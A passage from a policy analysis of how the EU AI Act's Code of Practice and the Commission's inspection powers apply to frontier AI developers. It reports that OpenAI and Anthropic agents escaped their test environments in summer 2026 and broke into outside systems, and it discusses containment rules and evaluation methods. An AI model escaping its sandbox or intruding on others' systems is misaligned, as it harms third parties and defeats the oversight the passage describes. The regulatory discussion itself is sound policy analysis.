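The Act requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods to evaluate models with systemic risk, but it leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the rest must show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that covers testing.

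Before release, a signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others. During development it runs lighter tests at points it has set in advance, such as when training compute reaches a given amount. After release it watches for new risks and sends the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months.

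The developer's staff do much of the testing, but independent outsiders must also evaluate the model. The Code makes exceptions if the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

Suppose, as before, that the company finds its model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Its safety framework must already define which levels of risk are acceptable and leave a margin for error. If this result is unacceptable, the EU rules, unlike SB 53, prohibit the company from going ahead with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk, for example by adding safeguards or limiting who can use the model. It must then assess the risk again. If the model is already on sale, the company may have to withdraw it.

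The company still defines acceptable risk itself, though it has to justify its definition to the AI Office. When it releases the model, it must also send the Office a report on the model's risks, safeguards and test results, but it can delay parts of the report for up to 15 working days if it provides an interim version. Officials may therefore read the worst results only after customers have begun using the model. The public receives at most a summary of the framework and the report.

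Signatories must report serious incidents within two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. They must report a breach even if nobody is hurt, which covers a major gap in SB 53.

### From documents to inspection

The Commission's powers come from three articles of the Act, and officials can combine them:

1. **Documents.** *Article 91* lets the Commission demand the records a developer must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying.
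2. **Evaluation.** *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. Independent experts can do the testing.
3. **Measures.** *Article 93* lets the Commission require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that breaks the rules or defies one of these demands risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit for the company in the example would be about $150 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

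The records help inspectors decide what to check, and the threat of an inspection gives the company a reason to keep accurate records. If the company reports that its model cannot help with a weapon but leaves out which version it tested or how many attempts the testers made, officials can ask for those details. If the answer is inadequate, they can demand access and repeat the test themselves. Neither California's officials nor the American testing centre can compel such an inspection.

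Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission's detailed rules, officials can ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what they are testing, so that it cannot prepare the model for their questions. When choosing outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the developer in the previous 12 months.

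The same rules give the Commission an emergency power to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can use this power if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. This is a form of approval power, but unlike under a licence, the developer may release its model unless the Commission blocks it. To block a model before release, officials must have learned enough by then, and the deadline for the risk report does not guarantee that they will.

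### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns OpenAI and Anthropic agents that left their test environments in summer 2026 and broke into outside systems. The systems belonged to Hugging Face in OpenAI's case and to three organisations in Anthropic's. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before its powers began. In September, the Commission confirmed that it had sent its first formal requests for information, but it did not name the recipients (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

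In October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, and that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had described the first requests to the AI Office's scientific advisers. One topic was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

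Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. As of 6 December it had not opened them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had only sent requests and was still studying the answers. The public record so far shows the Commission using its power to demand information, but not its powers to evaluate a model or order changes. The requests have at least obtained answers to questions that the companies' voluntary documents left open.

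#### The dispute over research

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because they happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to a second exclusion, in Article 2(8), for such activity before release. This exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape fits that category poorly, since the Act defines such testing as a planned trial to gather data.

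The main counterargument comes from Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. That word would have little effect if the duty covered nothing before release. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

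The answer may differ between the two OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol went on public sale that July, so the Commission can argue that its escape showed OpenAI had poorly assessed the risks of a commercial product. The research model that did most of the damage is a harder case, because OpenAI used it only internally. An earlier Commission document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), suggests that a company's internal use of a model with systemic risk can count as placing it on the market. That would more easily cover a model that writes code for the company's products than one that is only being tested.

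Both incidents also took place before the Commission could impose fines, although the underlying duties had applied for a year. The Commission's procedural rules let it penalise conduct up to five years old, but do not make clear whether that includes conduct from before August 2026.

If the lawyers who dispute the Act's reach are right, the Act does not cover the tests in which a capable agent may be least restrained, and the EU would need separate containment rules for those tests.

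### Objections from three sides

#### Developers

Meta declined to sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information. On training data, *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a Meta-funded policy brief, argues that countries with restrictive rules may lose the chance to develop models that understand their own languages and cultures. It supports the EU's present system, in which copyright owners can opt their work out of training, and warns against stricter rules. This argument concerns limits on using data, so it is not a strong objection to describing the data. An opt-out also works better if authors can find out who has been collecting their work.

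#### Rights holders

An author cannot learn from a completed template whether a developer used her book. The AI Office will not check for her either, because the Act rules out a work-by-work assessment. The Commission says that the law requires only a summary and that a more exact list could expose trade secrets. That is a fair reading of the law, but it does not explain why developers should be free to refuse questions about a particular domain, since a single answer would reveal little to a competitor.

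#### Safety researchers

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that developers still decide much of what counts as safe, as a conclusive test, or as a reason to stop testing. When OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's dangerous abilities, it counted each refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. A model that completed 40 tasks out of 100, failed 30 and refused 30 would score 70 by this method and 40 if refusals counted as failures. OpenAI's choice was the cautious one, but a regulator comparing two companies needs to know which method each used.

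Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of such choices and require every developer to explain how it made each one. The Office would not prescribe the choices themselves, because fixed standards might soon go out of date. This would make reports easier to compare, but a developer could still clearly explain a lax choice, so officials would need to be willing to reject choices that are too lax.

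The EU would also need enough staff. Christoph reports that the unit supervising models with systemic risk is small, and cites a recommendation from the policy group Pour Demain that the EU employ at least 160 people on general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These experts can warn of a danger and carry out evaluations, but few people outside the companies know how to test a frontier model, and some of those who do already work for developers under contract. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, which would give officials earlier access but need even more of these scarce experts.
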